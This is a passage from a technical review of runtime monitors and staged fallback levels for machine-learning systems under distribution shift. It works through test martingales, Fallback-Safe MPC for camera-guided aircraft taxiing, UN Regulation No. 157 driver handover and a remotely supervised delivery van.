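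### Changed customers or broken data

The failed join also makes it harder to tell how a shift affects accuracy. Recorded activity falls both when subscribers listen less and when the join fails, but more subscribers leave only in the first case. Leest and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's true features, X, from the recorded features, X*. A change in the population alters P(X) or P(Y | X), while a data fault alters P(X* | X).

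Leest and colleagues tested two common methods of estimating performance without new labels, each of which assumes one of these causes. Importance weighting gives labelled past cases more weight if cases like them have become more common, so it assumes the population has changed. Optimal transport matches new cases to similar labelled ones and uses their labels, so it assumes only the recording has changed. In one test, they increased the share of inactive subscribers. In another, they set the activity of a random half of subscribers to zero. The table shows the average error of each method's estimate of the F1 score over 30 repetitions.

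| Change | Assuming an unchanged F1 score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active subscribers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, or when both changes occurred together, the estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. An operator who used the wrong method to choose a fallback level could restrict a sound model or trust a failing one.

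Leest and colleagues propose counterfactual model testing, which reproduces both changes on labelled past data. If the system's logs show that a join failed for half of the subscribers, the operator causes the same failure in the past data and adjusts the mix of subscribers to match the current one. Because the labels are known, the operator can then measure the drop in performance. Removing the failure shows how much a repair would improve performance. In experiments with simulated faults on real datasets, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates. The approach can only reproduce faults that appear in the operator's logs.

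### How to validate a proxy

Engineers often rely on proxies for model performance that nobody has properly checked. Leest and colleagues note that engineers use measures of feature drift and data faults because labels are missing, even though these measures correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance. Naveed and colleagues list validating proxies as one of six directions for future work. In their review, 24 approaches had been evaluated offline or under controlled conditions, nearly three times as many as in live production.

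An operator can validate a proxy on past data before using it to trigger a fallback. The operator first decides how much additional error counts as harmful and fixes the batch size and the threshold. The next step is to collect labelled examples of shifts, such as data from earlier crises, data from other sites, and faults replayed as in counterfactual testing. Some of these shifts must be harmless, because otherwise a monitor that responds to every change would look perfect. Replayed faults can be harmful or harmless. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating another feature may do serious damage.

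The next table shows invented results for a lender's disagreement monitor, with a tolerance of two percentage points.

| Test data | Change in the model's error | Batches with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged population | None | 9% |
| Applicants from a new region | +0.3 points | 14% |
| Applicants from a campaign for students | +0.5 points | 62% |
| Applicants during the last recession | +4.0 points | 71% |
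| Failed join that sets existing debts to zero | +7.0 points | 6% |

The monitor detects the recession fairly well but raises frequent false alarms about students. It misses the failed join, the most harmful change, because every model rates an applicant without debts as safe. An average over all five rows would have hidden both problems. The lender could warn the monitoring team before each student campaign and set a separate alarm on the share of applicants with zero debt.

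When testing a monitor, the number of separate shifts matters more than the number of batches. A hundred batches of students from one campaign show how the monitor responds to that campaign, but very little about how it responds to other harmless changes. Even if a monitor raised no alarms in 30 separate harmless shifts, its false alarm rate across such shifts could still be almost 10%. The public benchmarks for D3M and Detectron cover three harmful shifts, which is too few to predict how well either would detect a new one.

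The error rates also help decide how strong the response to an alarm should be. If a harmful shift occurs in one week in twenty, and the monitor detects 80% of these shifts but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other weeks, only about 30% of its alarms are correct. Such an alarm justifies sending more cases to staff and ordering a small audit with true labels, but hardly justifies stopping the system entirely.

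Once the monitor is running, the operator should store every reading, including those that caused no alarm, and compare each with the actual outcome once it is known. Checking only the alarms would reveal false alarms but not missed shifts. The comparison also tests the monitor on changes nobody anticipated.

A model update requires new validation because the threshold depends on the model. Suppose the lender sets a threshold of 0.5 for the D3M example with ten predictions at 95% confidence, then replaces the model with one that is normally 99% confident. For the new model, φ is usually 0.2 or 0.3. If drift lowers its confidence to 95%, φ rises to 0.4 or 0.5. That is clearly abnormal for this model, but the old threshold would miss the change in almost three-quarters of batches. Recalculating the threshold on unshifted data takes little time and needs no labels. The lender should also rerun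 the stored harmful and harmless shifts, since the new model may fail on different ones.

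## Camera-guided aircraft taxiing

A lender can spend weeks at a lower fallback level while its staff look for the cause of an alarm, but an aircraft steering along a runway by camera may have only seconds before a wrong estimate takes it onto the grass. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, studied camera-guided taxiing in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A neural network uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A controller steers using these estimates and must keep the aircraft within six metres of the centreline.

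The network learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In 20 simulated runs that began in clear weather, rain started after 20 seconds. The estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time. An operator therefore needs an alarm that can go off during a run. Detecting slower changes, such as a camera that degrades over months, requires an alarm that compares many runs.

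### Alarms that allow continuous checking

The operator has to keep testing to catch slow changes, so false alarms accumulate. If a daily test has a 1% false alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 97%. Test martingales, an alternative to Podkopaev and Ramdas's confidence bounds, use a betting game based on p-values.

A conformal p-value shows how unusual a new case is compared with earlier ones. Suppose an airport has recorded the network's largest position error in each of 99 taxi runs, and four of these errors are larger than the one in the next run. The p-value is then

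p = (4 + u) / 100,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that lets p take any value between 0.04 and 0.05. If all 100 runs took place under the same conditions, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any distribution of errors, but the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive video frames are not exchangeable because each closely resembles the one before, so the airport should count a whole run as one case.

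Now imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each run that the p-value will be low. The run multiplies the gambler's wealth by h(p), a function that must average exactly 1 when p is uniform. One valid choice is

h(p) = 0.5 p^(−0.5).

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row turn one unit into 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

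Without a shift, the game is fair. The expected wealth after each run equals the wealth before it, which makes the wealth, M_t, a martingale. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching c units. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. But whenever the gambler reaches the threshold, the final wealth is at least c. The chance of reaching it, multiplied by c, therefore cannot exceed 1:

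P(M_t ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c

This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts and however often the airport checks.

The drawback is that the longer the system has worked well, the longer the alarm takes to come after a fault. Although the game is fair, the wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per run when there is no shift, leaving only about four billionths of a unit after 100 normal runs. If a fault then produces a p-value of 0.01 on every run, the wealth takes 15 runs to reach 100, compared with three runs for a fault at the start.

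One remedy is to let new gamblers join at later runs and add up everyone's wealth. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes two versions. In the first, the starting stakes add up to at most one unit, and raising an alarm when the combined wealth reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α. In the second, every gambler starts with a full unit, and an alarm at γ ensures only that the first false alarm takes at least γ runs on average. With ten runs a day, a threshold of 100 in the second version could mean a false alarm every ten days.

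### Thresholds of 20 and 100

The operator can use the original game to define two fallback levels without any past examples of drift. Suppose when the wealth reaches 20, the airport limits camera steering to half speed, with a pilot's hands on the controls. At 100, pilots steer by hand until engineers have found the cause. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever entering the restricted level is at most 5%, and of ever losing camera steering at most 1%.

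When the wealth is 20, a single p-value of 0.01 is enough to raise it to 100. A sudden fault can therefore take the system through the restricted level in one run, while a slowly degrading camera may keep it there for many runs. If the wealth is exactly 20 when the restriction starts and nothing has changed, the chance that it later reaches 100 is at most one in five.

A fall in wealth is a poor reason to lift the restriction, because errors may shrink at half speed even if the camera is still faulty. The airport should find and fix the cause before restarting the game with one unit of wealth. Each restart adds up to one percentage point to the overall chance of a false alarm at a wealth of 100, so ten restarts could raise that chance from 1% to 11%.

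### Finding the cause of a shift

An alarm alone doesn't show whether the airport should replace the camera or retrain the network. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) look for the cause by running several martingales at once. A worn sensor makes the images grainier but should leave the distribution of the aircraft's deviations from the centreline unchanged, while a new airport changes both. One martingale therefore monitors the images and another the system's outputs.

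Neither martingale needs labels. Each uses a classifier that tries to tell recent samples from old ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier is right half the time. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 2e/(1 + e), about 1.46, and a wrong guess by 2/(1 + e), about 0.54. These factors average 1, so Ville's inequality applies. The alarm threshold is a wealth of 100, which takes at least 13 correct guesses to reach.

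The table compares the average number of samples before an alarm with the results of an earlier conformal method by the mathematician Vladimir Vovk. The last two rows are for a real robot that floats on a smooth granite table and navigates by camera.

| Setting | Change | Hindy and colleagues | Vovk's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated taxiing | Noise in the images | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| | New airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |
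| Floating robot | Noise in the images | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| | New starting position | 18.2 | 58.3 |

Neither method raised a false alarm in the trials without a shift. An average of 14.9 is close to the minimum of 13, so the classifier must have made only about one mistake per trial. Fainter noise would take longer to detect. Hindy and colleagues describe their method as up to five times faster than earlier work, but the largest speedup in these averages is 3.2 times.

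Diagnosis matters because the wrong repair may help little. The next table shows the mean squared error of the network's estimates after different responses to the shift. The error was 0.17 before the shift.

| Change | No response | Retraining on all data equally | Replacing the sensor | Retraining with more weight on recent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the images | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.175 | 0.428 |
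| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

At the new airport, replacing a healthy sensor changed almost nothing. Replacing a noisy one gave an excellent result, but this is weak evidence about real repairs, because in a simulation the replacement presumably just removes the noise that the researchers had added.

Hindy and colleagues also compared their monitored system with one that received every repair on a fixed schedule. When shifts came every 100 iterations on average and maintenance was also done every 100, the scheduled system crashed 5.6 times per 1,000 iterations. Maintaining it twice as often reduced this to 3.8 crashes, while the monitored system never crashed. A shift just after maintenance could cause a crash within 45 iterations, long before the next maintenance. Alarms after 15 to 22 samples leave time to act, but an average delay of 63 samples, as with Vovk's method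 at the new airport, would often be too long.

The diagnosis depends on which martingale raises the alarm first, because a strong shift eventually affects several of them. When the researchers added a martingale for image brightness and then changed the brightness, all three martingales reached the threshold. The brightness martingale reached it first in 89% of trials. In the other 11%, an operator who trusted the first alarm would have replaced a working sensor. If a fault is one the designers did not anticipate, the first alarm will point to one of the causes they did. Each extra martingale also adds false alarms, so three martingales with a threshold of 100 have a combined false alarm probability of up to 3%.

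### Adapting to mild covariate shift

An ordinary test martingale can also raise an alarm about a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. This change is harmless because the training data include many young adults, and their risk is easier to predict. The paper's weighted martingales account for such changes through importance weighting.

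The weighted p-value of a new error v is

p = Σ wᵢ (1[vᵢ > v] + u · 1[vᵢ = v]),

where the sum includes the new case and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to g(xᵢ)/f(xᵢ), the frequency of inputs like xᵢ now divided by their frequency before. Suppose 20% of an airport's recorded runs took place at dusk, but now half of them do. Errors above one metre occur in 2% of daytime runs and 20% of dusk runs. Without weights, an error of one metre gets a p-value of about 0.056. With weights, it gets 0.11, because the larger share of dusk runs already explains some of the large errors.

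However, a weighted martingale can stay below its threshold while the model gets worse. In this example, the share of runs with errors above one metre has almost doubled. Prinster and colleagues treat a shift as benign if the model's prediction intervals, recalculated with the weights, still contain the true value at the specified rate. The recalculated intervals may be wider, which is acceptable if the controller uses them and steers more cautiously, but not if it still uses the old ones.

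The weighted martingale monitors prediction errors, so it needs labels, in this case the aircraft's true position. A second martingale monitors only the inputs and starts the reweighting when it detects a change. Together they help identify the cause.

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights can handle |
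| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for the weights |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept drift |

If covariate shift and concept drift occur together, both martingales react, and the operator may wrongly attribute the problem to the inputs alone.

In a test on US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The 90% prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the true values, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. The weighted one did not. In a test with artificially brightened photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes. It raised one only when the brightening was severe and 30% of the photographs were unaltered.

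They also measured how quickly the method detects concept drift. On three datasets about medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 cases on average to detect it, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test at the same 1% limit on false alarms. Ordinary martingales were just as fast, so the weights did not cause this advantage. The gap was much smaller when the researchers allowed one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average, and it disappeared on the bike rental data. Podkopaev and Ramdas test for a rise in the error rate, while a martingale can also react to intervals that have become needlessly wide.

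The 1/c limit on false alarms is less secure for weighted martingales than for ordinary ones. Prinster and colleagues had to correct their main theorem because it omitted a condition on how new cases may depend on the order of past ones. Without it, the p-values can help predict one another. In their counterexample, a gambler can make an expected profit of 8.3% on a bet even though nothing has changed. The covariate shift they test for meets the condition.

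Once the practical algorithm starts to adapt, it compares all new cases with the same fixed set of past ones. If that set contains unusually small errors, every later error looks large, and the wealth may grow without any shift. The guarantee therefore requires a set large enough to match the true distribution, or a fresh set for each new case. An airport with a few hundred recorded runs should treat the 1% limit as an approximation.

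### An alarm within a single run

None of these martingales would protect the aircraft in the rain, because they need evidence from several runs. Hindy and colleagues separate a safety fallback, which must start within the run, from responses to a lasting shift, which can wait until later runs. Sinha and colleagues use a score that the aircraft can calculate at every moment. A second neural network, an autoencoder, compresses each camera image and reconstructs it. This network, too, learned from clear-morning images, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar scenes poorly. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score, and a high score suggests that the position estimate may be wrong.

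The researchers choose the alarm threshold from recorded failures. They simulate runs in varied weather, where the true position is always known, and note each run's score at the first perception fault, when the estimate is wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. Suppose 49 runs contain a fault. An operator who will accept missing about 10% of faults can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 49 scores. If another faulty run occurs under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 possible ranks among the others. Five of those ranks are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 10%.

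Taking only one score per run avoids the problem that successive frames are not exchangeable. The formal guarantee is

P(no alarm by the first fault | a fault occurs) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of recorded faults and TV measures how much the cases at the first fault now differ from the recorded ones. With δ = 10%, n = 49 and unchanged conditions, the limit is 12%. If the aircraft meets snow for the first time, TV may be large, and the operator cannot calculate it without further assumptions.

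Unlike Ville's inequality, which limits only false alarms, the calibrated threshold limits only missed faults. Even a useless score could meet this limit, because the system would raise an alarm almost all the time. The operator therefore has to measure the false alarm rate in tests.

Stricter limits also require more recorded faults. A limit of δ requires at least 1/δ − 1, which is 19 for a limit of 5%, 99 for 1%, and almost a million for one in a million. Calibrating from recorded faults alone is therefore impractical for the very low failure rates that passengers would expect.

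### A fallback that stays within reach

A prompt alarm helps only if the aircraft can still reach safety. When the camera fails in this simulation, the aircraft can still measure its speed but not its position or heading, and its fallback is to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues define a "recovery set" as the states in which a vehicle can safely remain using only its working sensors, despite disturbances such as wind. In their model, an aircraft stopped on the runway is in this set.

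Their method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans each time: a normal plan that uses the camera and a fallback plan that doesn't. Let R_k be the set of all states the vehicle might be in after k steps of the fallback plan, given the largest tolerated estimation error and the worst disturbance. The controller accepts a fallback plan only if

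R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T, and R_(T+1) ⊆ X_R,

where X is the set of safe states and X_R is the recovery set. In other words, the vehicle must be safe at every step and must end in the recovery set, wherever it really is within the tolerated error.

Both plans must also begin with the same action. If the alarm goes off one step later, the vehicle has already completed the first step of a workable fallback plan and can continue with that plan's second step. If there is no alarm, the controller calculates two new plans.

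This restricts normal operation, as an example with invented speeds shows. Suppose the aircraft can brake at 1 m/s² in a straight line, and the camera places it exactly on the centreline. The aircraft may actually be 1.3 metres to one side and pointing 7 degrees outward.

| Speed when braking starts | Stopping distance | Sideways movement | Final distance from centreline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 18 m | 2.2 m | 3.5 m |
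| 8 m/s | 32 m | 3.9 m | 5.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 50 m | 6.1 m | 7.4 m |

At 10 m/s, the aircraft could end up beyond the six-metre limit, so the controller must keep the speed below about 8.8 m/s even while the camera works perfectly. If the camera shows the aircraft two metres from the centreline, the maximum speed falls to about 6.7 m/s. The fallback must be planned before the alarm, because an aircraft at 10 m/s can't shorten its stopping distance afterwards.

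Raising the tolerated error therefore makes the aircraft taxi more slowly on every run, while lowering it allows higher speeds but causes more stops, because more estimates count as faults.

### When landing or stopping is dangerous

Landing, stopping or handing control to a person can fail as a fallback, although many designs treat these actions as safe in any situation. Sinha and colleagues show this with a simulated drone that, in one scenario, loses its camera-based position while coming in to land. It cannot finish the landing without knowing its height, so its fallback is to climb into open space. A controller that assumed the camera would always work crashed the drone into the ground.

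In the other scenario, the drone had to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a busy road, and its fallback was to land. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed the drone on the near side, where it could still land safely, and let it cross only after finding a plan that would end on the far side. The researchers also tested a controller that looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed, and it landed the drone on the road. The simulations of both scenarios used a perfect fault alarm, so they tested the planning but not the fault detection.

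Stopping an aircraft on a runway can be dangerous too, because another aircraft may be about to land. The taxiing model includes no other traffic and treats any position within six metres of the centreline as safe. A real operator would have to define the recovery set to account for the surroundings, for example by requiring a clear runway or an immediate warning to air traffic control. Stopping a car in a live traffic lane raises the same problem.

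### Results of the taxiing simulations

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 simulated runs and tested it on 900 others. The type, severity and starting time of bad weather varied randomly. The rate of missed faults stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. With limits as low as 5%, the system stopped almost no aircraft whose camera estimates stayed within tolerance.

With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have left it without the fallback. The other stops were unnecessary, partly because an estimate can briefly be wrong by more than 1.3 metres without causing an accident.

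These results depend on the test weather coming from the same distribution as the calibration weather. The researchers stress that calibration took far fewer samples than the 40,000 images used for training, but each calibration sample is a whole run containing many images. The operator must also know the aircraft's true position throughout each run to find the first fault.

The system also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. The aircraft brakes and stays where it is, even if the rain stops a minute later. Sinha and colleagues leave this problem for future work. Hindy and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Fallback-Safe MPC, suggest combining their martingales with methods of this kind. The anomaly score could stop the aircraft during a run, and a martingale could set the fallback level for the start of the next run. The martingale would have to include runs that ended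 in a stop, because leaving out the worst runs would hide the drift.

### Recovery instead of abstention

Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, object to systems that detect a shift and then stop making decisions. Such systems may raise alarms about shifts that the model can handle. In hospitals, needless alarms lead to alarm fatigue and endanger patients. Stopping also leaves nobody in charge if no person can take over.

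They propose monitoring safety directly instead of changes in the data. In one of their examples, a monitor predicts the path of a simulated self-driving vehicle and calculates how close it will come to breaking a safety rule. The monitor adds an uncertainty margin that adapts to recent prediction errors. For a taxiing aircraft, the rule would be to stay within six metres of the centreline. If the monitor predicted that the aircraft would be 4.5 metres from the centreline, a two-metre margin would trigger an alarm but a one-metre margin would not.

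Lin and Lee report that the monitor raised timely alarms and missed few violations even under distribution shift, but it must become more efficient to run in real time. They acknowledge that the safety monitor must also remain reliable under shift. This approach could prevent many of the unnecessary stops in the taxiing simulations, but it is harder to apply when the camera is the only source of the aircraft's position, because a faulty estimate can also make the predicted path look safe.

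In their other example, a program trained by reinforcement learning tries to repair the input so that the model can keep working without retraining. The program chooses a series of image corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, that bring new images closer to the training data. In tests on image classifiers, this restored part of the accuracy lost to bad weather and image corruption.

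Partial recovery may be enough for sorting photographs, but a taxiing aircraft would still need a fallback for the remaining errors. The objection about inaction applies less to Fallback-Safe MPC than to a system that switches off, because the Fallback-Safe MPC controller has a tested plan for operating without the camera, although that plan still ends with a stationary aircraft that someone has to move.

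Correcting images can also make the anomaly alarm less sensitive. If heavy rain hides the centreline, the corrected image may look as if it was taken on a clear morning and get a low anomaly score, even though the information needed for steering is missing. An operator who combines image correction with the alarm should therefore also calculate the score from the original image, and recalibrate the threshold with the corrections switched on, because the corrections change which images lead to faults.

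## Staged handover in automated vehicles

The taxiing aircraft's only fallback was to brake to a stop. A car with automated lane keeping can also hand control to the person in the driving seat, who may be watching a screen and need several seconds to take in the traffic. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets times and braking limits for this handover. It covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate without driver input at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

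The numbers below are from the version that took effect on 4 January 2023. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists further amendments up to January 2026, so some details may have changed. One of these, Supplement 4, deals with lane changes and the wording on engine restarts. Its summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, mentions no change to the handover times or braking limits.

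### Five levels in Regulation No. 157

The regulation doesn't number its levels, but its rules amount to five.

| Level | Entry condition | Behaviour of the car | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal operation | The driver switches the system on and all conditions hold | Drives itself | None needed |
| 2. Lower speed | Bad weather or a shorter sensor range | Drives itself at a lower maximum speed | Conditions improve |
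| 3. Transition demand | Limit of the operating domain, a failure, or an absent or inattentive driver | Keeps driving and calls on the driver to take over | The driver takes over, or at least 10 seconds pass |
| 4. Minimum risk manoeuvre | No response from the driver, or a severe failure | Brakes to a standstill | The driver takes over, or the car stops |
| 5. Off | The driver has taken over, or the car has stopped | Leaves all driving to the driver | The driver switches the system on again, after an engine restart if the car completed level 4 |

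The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. If the car can predict that it will leave this domain, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue a transition demand, which calls the driver to take over, early enough to stop before leaving the domain if nobody responds. The same principle applies to keeping a safe stop within reach of the taxiing aircraft. For events that the car can't predict, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the transition demand starts when the car detects them.

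A transition demand cannot be withdrawn. If heavy rain triggers one but ends three seconds later, the driver must still take over or the car will stop. This rule prevents rapid switching more strictly than the hysteresis in the loan example.

The car also checks whether the driver is ready. To take over during a transition demand, the driver can either steer while holding the wheel or hold the wheel while looking at the road or mirrors. Once the system is off, emergency braking stays available, but the car is not allowed to switch automatically to a simpler function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, presumably because a driver might then believe that the car is still driving.

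### Emergency braking

In an emergency, the car has no time to hand over to the driver. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 108 km/h (30 m/s), stopping at 5 m/s² takes 90 metres. If a stationary obstacle appears closer than that, the car must brake as hard as necessary and may also swerve if that is safe.

During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay a driver's attempt to switch it off until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or suppress a driver's input if that input would cause an imminent collision. The car briefly has more authority over the driver than in normal operation, and the system continues to operate afterwards, so emergency braking is not a fallback level.

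### From heavy rain to standstill

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h when it detects rain too heavy for its sensors. The driver doesn't respond, and the car keeps its speed until the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. The table uses the earliest permitted start for that manoeuvre and constant braking at 4 m/s², which the car should aim not to exceed.

| Time | Event | Speed | Distance travelled |
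|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car starts the transition demand with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and switches off films and other entertainment on its displays | 108 km/h | 0 m |
| 4 s | The car must have escalated the warning by now, including a vibration or similar physical signal | 108 km/h | 120 m |
| 10 s | The minimum risk manoeuvre begins, and the hazard lights come on | 108 km/h | 300 m |
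| 13 s | The car may normally start a lane change towards a safer stopping place from this point | 65 km/h | 372 m |
| 17.5 s | The car stands still and the system switches off | 0 km/h | 413 m |

At 130 km/h, the same sequence takes 19 seconds and covers 524 metres. Braking may briefly exceed 4 m/s² to alert the driver or in a severe failure. The ten-second wait is a minimum, and the clause that sets it doesn't give a maximum.

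The car may need to drive outside its operating domain while it waits for the driver to take over. If it detects that lane markings are missing 150 metres ahead and keeps its speed, it reaches that stretch after five seconds, when the driver has at least five more seconds to respond. Even if it slows at 2 m/s², it gets there after 6.3 seconds. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to follow a suitable path based on the surrounding traffic and the road when no markings are visible.

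Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so a system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must choose the stopping place, such as the hard shoulder, that reduces risk most under the circumstances. If it can't get there, it stops in its own lane.

The sequence takes longer if the driver falls asleep. The system must treat a driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. It then issues a warning, and after 15 seconds without a suitable response it starts the transition demand. With the ten-second wait and braking from 108 km/h, the vehicle can travel for up to 62.5 seconds and almost 1.8 kilometres between the last signs of availability and standstill. This delay is tolerable because the system is still working. It would be much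 more dangerous after a sensor failure, so failures trigger the transition demand immediately.

### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

A vehicle without a driver can't use level 3. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, number 185, covers vehicles from cars, buses and trucks to light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The forum amended the draft's fallback requirements before adopting it.

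The regulation centres on a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. As part of this argument, the proposed parallel global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting on its safety after deployment. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the aim as common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

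Regulation No. 157 still matters for cars with drivers. A proposed amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt only lane keeping systems already approved under the new regulation. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the new rules in the federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but sees them as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

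### The dependability cage

In a driverless vehicle, a remote operator can take the place of the driver. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this arrangement for a parcel delivery van. An onboard monitor, called a dependability cage, checks the van while it drives and reports problems to a control centre, where an operator sees live sensor data and can intervene.

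The cage checks that a safe zone is free of obstacles and that the camera image is sharp enough. It calculates the zone from the van's speed and steering angle. The van's laser scanner measures distances to points on nearby surfaces, and the cage assumes there is an obstacle if more than a set number of these points lie inside the zone. Leaves on the lens or poor light can reduce the image's sharpness below its threshold.

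| Level | Control of the van | Responsibility for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | The van drives itself | Van |
| Limited autonomous driving | The van drives itself with a smaller safety distance | Shared by van and operator |
| Remote manual driving | The operator drives | Operator |
| Emergency stop | The van stands still | Operator |

If either check fails, the van goes straight to an emergency stop. If a rubbish bin narrows the road, the operator looks at the camera image and selects limited autonomous driving, provided there is enough room. The van passes the bin with a smaller safety distance and sends a request to return to full autonomous driving, which the operator must approve. If a person is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits until the road is clear and then restores full autonomous driving. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the postman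 to remove them.

In these scenarios, the cage can reduce the van's autonomy on its own, but only the operator can restore it. This protects against a faulty monitor that wrongly reports that a problem has gone. However, limited autonomous driving relaxes the safety requirement that caused the stop, so it is safe only if the operator can judge the gap from a video image and react in time. The fallback levels in the loan and hospital examples, by contrast, kept or tightened their safety margins.

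The design also has no equivalent of the ten-second limit, because the van waits for the operator. A slow response blocks the road rather than causing an immediate crash. But if many vehicles stop at once, as Waymo's did during a power outage in San Francisco, they can overload the remote staff.

### Laboratory and test-track results

Aniculaesei and colleagues first ran a delivery route in the laboratory with a one-eighth-scale model car. The cage detected obstacles and leaves on the camera lens, and the operator restored autonomous driving after each stop. They then tested a full-size electric vehicle on a track in Brunswick, Germany. Both trials used parcel-delivery scenarios without real customers.

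The full-size vehicle needed different settings. Its laser scanners produced far more data, and sunlight and other outdoor conditions added noise that could look like obstacles. The researchers filtered out this noise and recalculated the safe zone from test drives. Operators of such a monitor should therefore not copy thresholds between vehicles, even if the software is the same.

After the adjustments, the vehicle drove towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s. According to the article, the cage detected the object and requested an emergency stop one metre before impact. This can't be right if the vehicle avoided the object by braking. Stopping within one metre takes a deceleration of 12.5 m/s² from 5 m/s and 200 m/s² from 20 m/s, well beyond what ordinary tyres can achieve. The researchers may have meant that the vehicle stopped one metre short of the object.

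In another test, the cage detected a translucent bag over the camera. The researchers call their evaluation qualitative and give no false alarm rate, missed detection rate or operator response time. The tests show that the handover can work in a few staged situations, but not how often it would fail on public roads. The scenarios don't include remote manual driving.

Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote the rules for changing levels in a form that allows model checking, in which software searches every state the rules can produce for one that violates a stated requirement. They used it to show that the vehicle is always in one of the four defined levels, and they argue that it stays safe during a transfer if communication and sensor delays are negligible. With a network delay of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle at 20 m/s travels another six metres before an operator's command arrives. The check also covers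 only the switching rules. If the laser scanner misses an obstacle, the vehicle will stay in full autonomous driving, as the rules specify, and may crash.

### Failed components, unsuitable conditions and drift

A vehicle may need a fallback when it leaves its operating domain, when a component fails, or when statistical drift makes its model less reliable. The regulation and the cage study mainly address failures and unsuitable conditions.

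| Trigger | Example | Regulation No. 157 | Cage study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed component | Broken radar sensor | Immediate transition demand; the car may start a minimum risk manoeuvre at once if the failure is severe | Emergency stop for a covered camera; no described test of an internal fault |
| Left operating domain | Heavy rain or darkness | Transition demand on detection, or in advance if the car can foresee the event | Emergency stop if poor light blurs the image |
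| Statistical drift | The model misses a new type of trailer more often | No specific trigger while driving | No trigger; a monitor for unfamiliar situations is planned |

The obstacle tests fit none of these categories. A bin in a narrow road is a difficult case, but it doesn't mean the vehicle or its model has become less reliable.

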